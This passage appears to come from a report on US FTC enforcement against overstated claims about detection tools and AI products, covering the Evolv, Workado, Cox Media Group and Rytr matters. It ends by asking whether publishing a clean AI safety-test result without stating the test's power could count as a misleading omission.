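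Evolv denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. The proposed settlement let certain schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons, how often they raise false alarms, or "the results of any testing". In 2023, Evolv had warned that a new setting would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms. The FTC mentioned this warning when it announced the case but evidently did not think it excused the advertising.

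Workado overstated the scope of its tool for detecting AI-written text. It claimed more than 98 percent accuracy "across all types of text from generative AI programs", according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that the model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing, and that it was 53 percent accurate in independent tests on general text. If the tool was equally accurate on human and AI text, a "human" verdict would divide the odds that AI wrote the text by about 50 at 98 percent accuracy, but would reduce them by only about a tenth at 53 percent.

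According to the FTC, its final order of August 2025 lets Workado make claims about how well its detector works only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) noted that the standards for such evidence were still developing but would probably require information about how a model was trained and tested.

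More recent cases include cruder deceptions. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay a total of $930,000. The firms had allegedly sold advertising by claiming to have an AI tool that listened to conversations through smart devices, when no such tool existed. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the agency's thirteenth case about overstated AI claims since 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the two counts must use different definitions.

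In the Cox case, the FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox misleading marketing material to use on its customers. A scanner company that gave online marketplaces a misleading "clean" badge to display might face a similar charge. But the FTC has become more careful about such charges. DLA Piper reports that in December 2025 the agency cancelled an earlier order against the AI company Rytr and criticised the breadth of a charge of this type.

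The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating AI developers themselves, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). It then subpoenaed both companies (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). The agency gave no details when it confirmed the investigation, and nothing it has announced indicates that it is examining how the companies describe clean tests.

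In the Evolv, Workado and Cox cases, the FTC objected to claims that it considered false or unsupported. "Verified safe" could be challenged on the same grounds. A company that reported only "No harmful answers in 520 requests" would be much harder to challenge, because the statement is true. US law also covers misleading omissions, but none of these cases tested whether a company may publish a clean result without saying how likely the test was to find anything.
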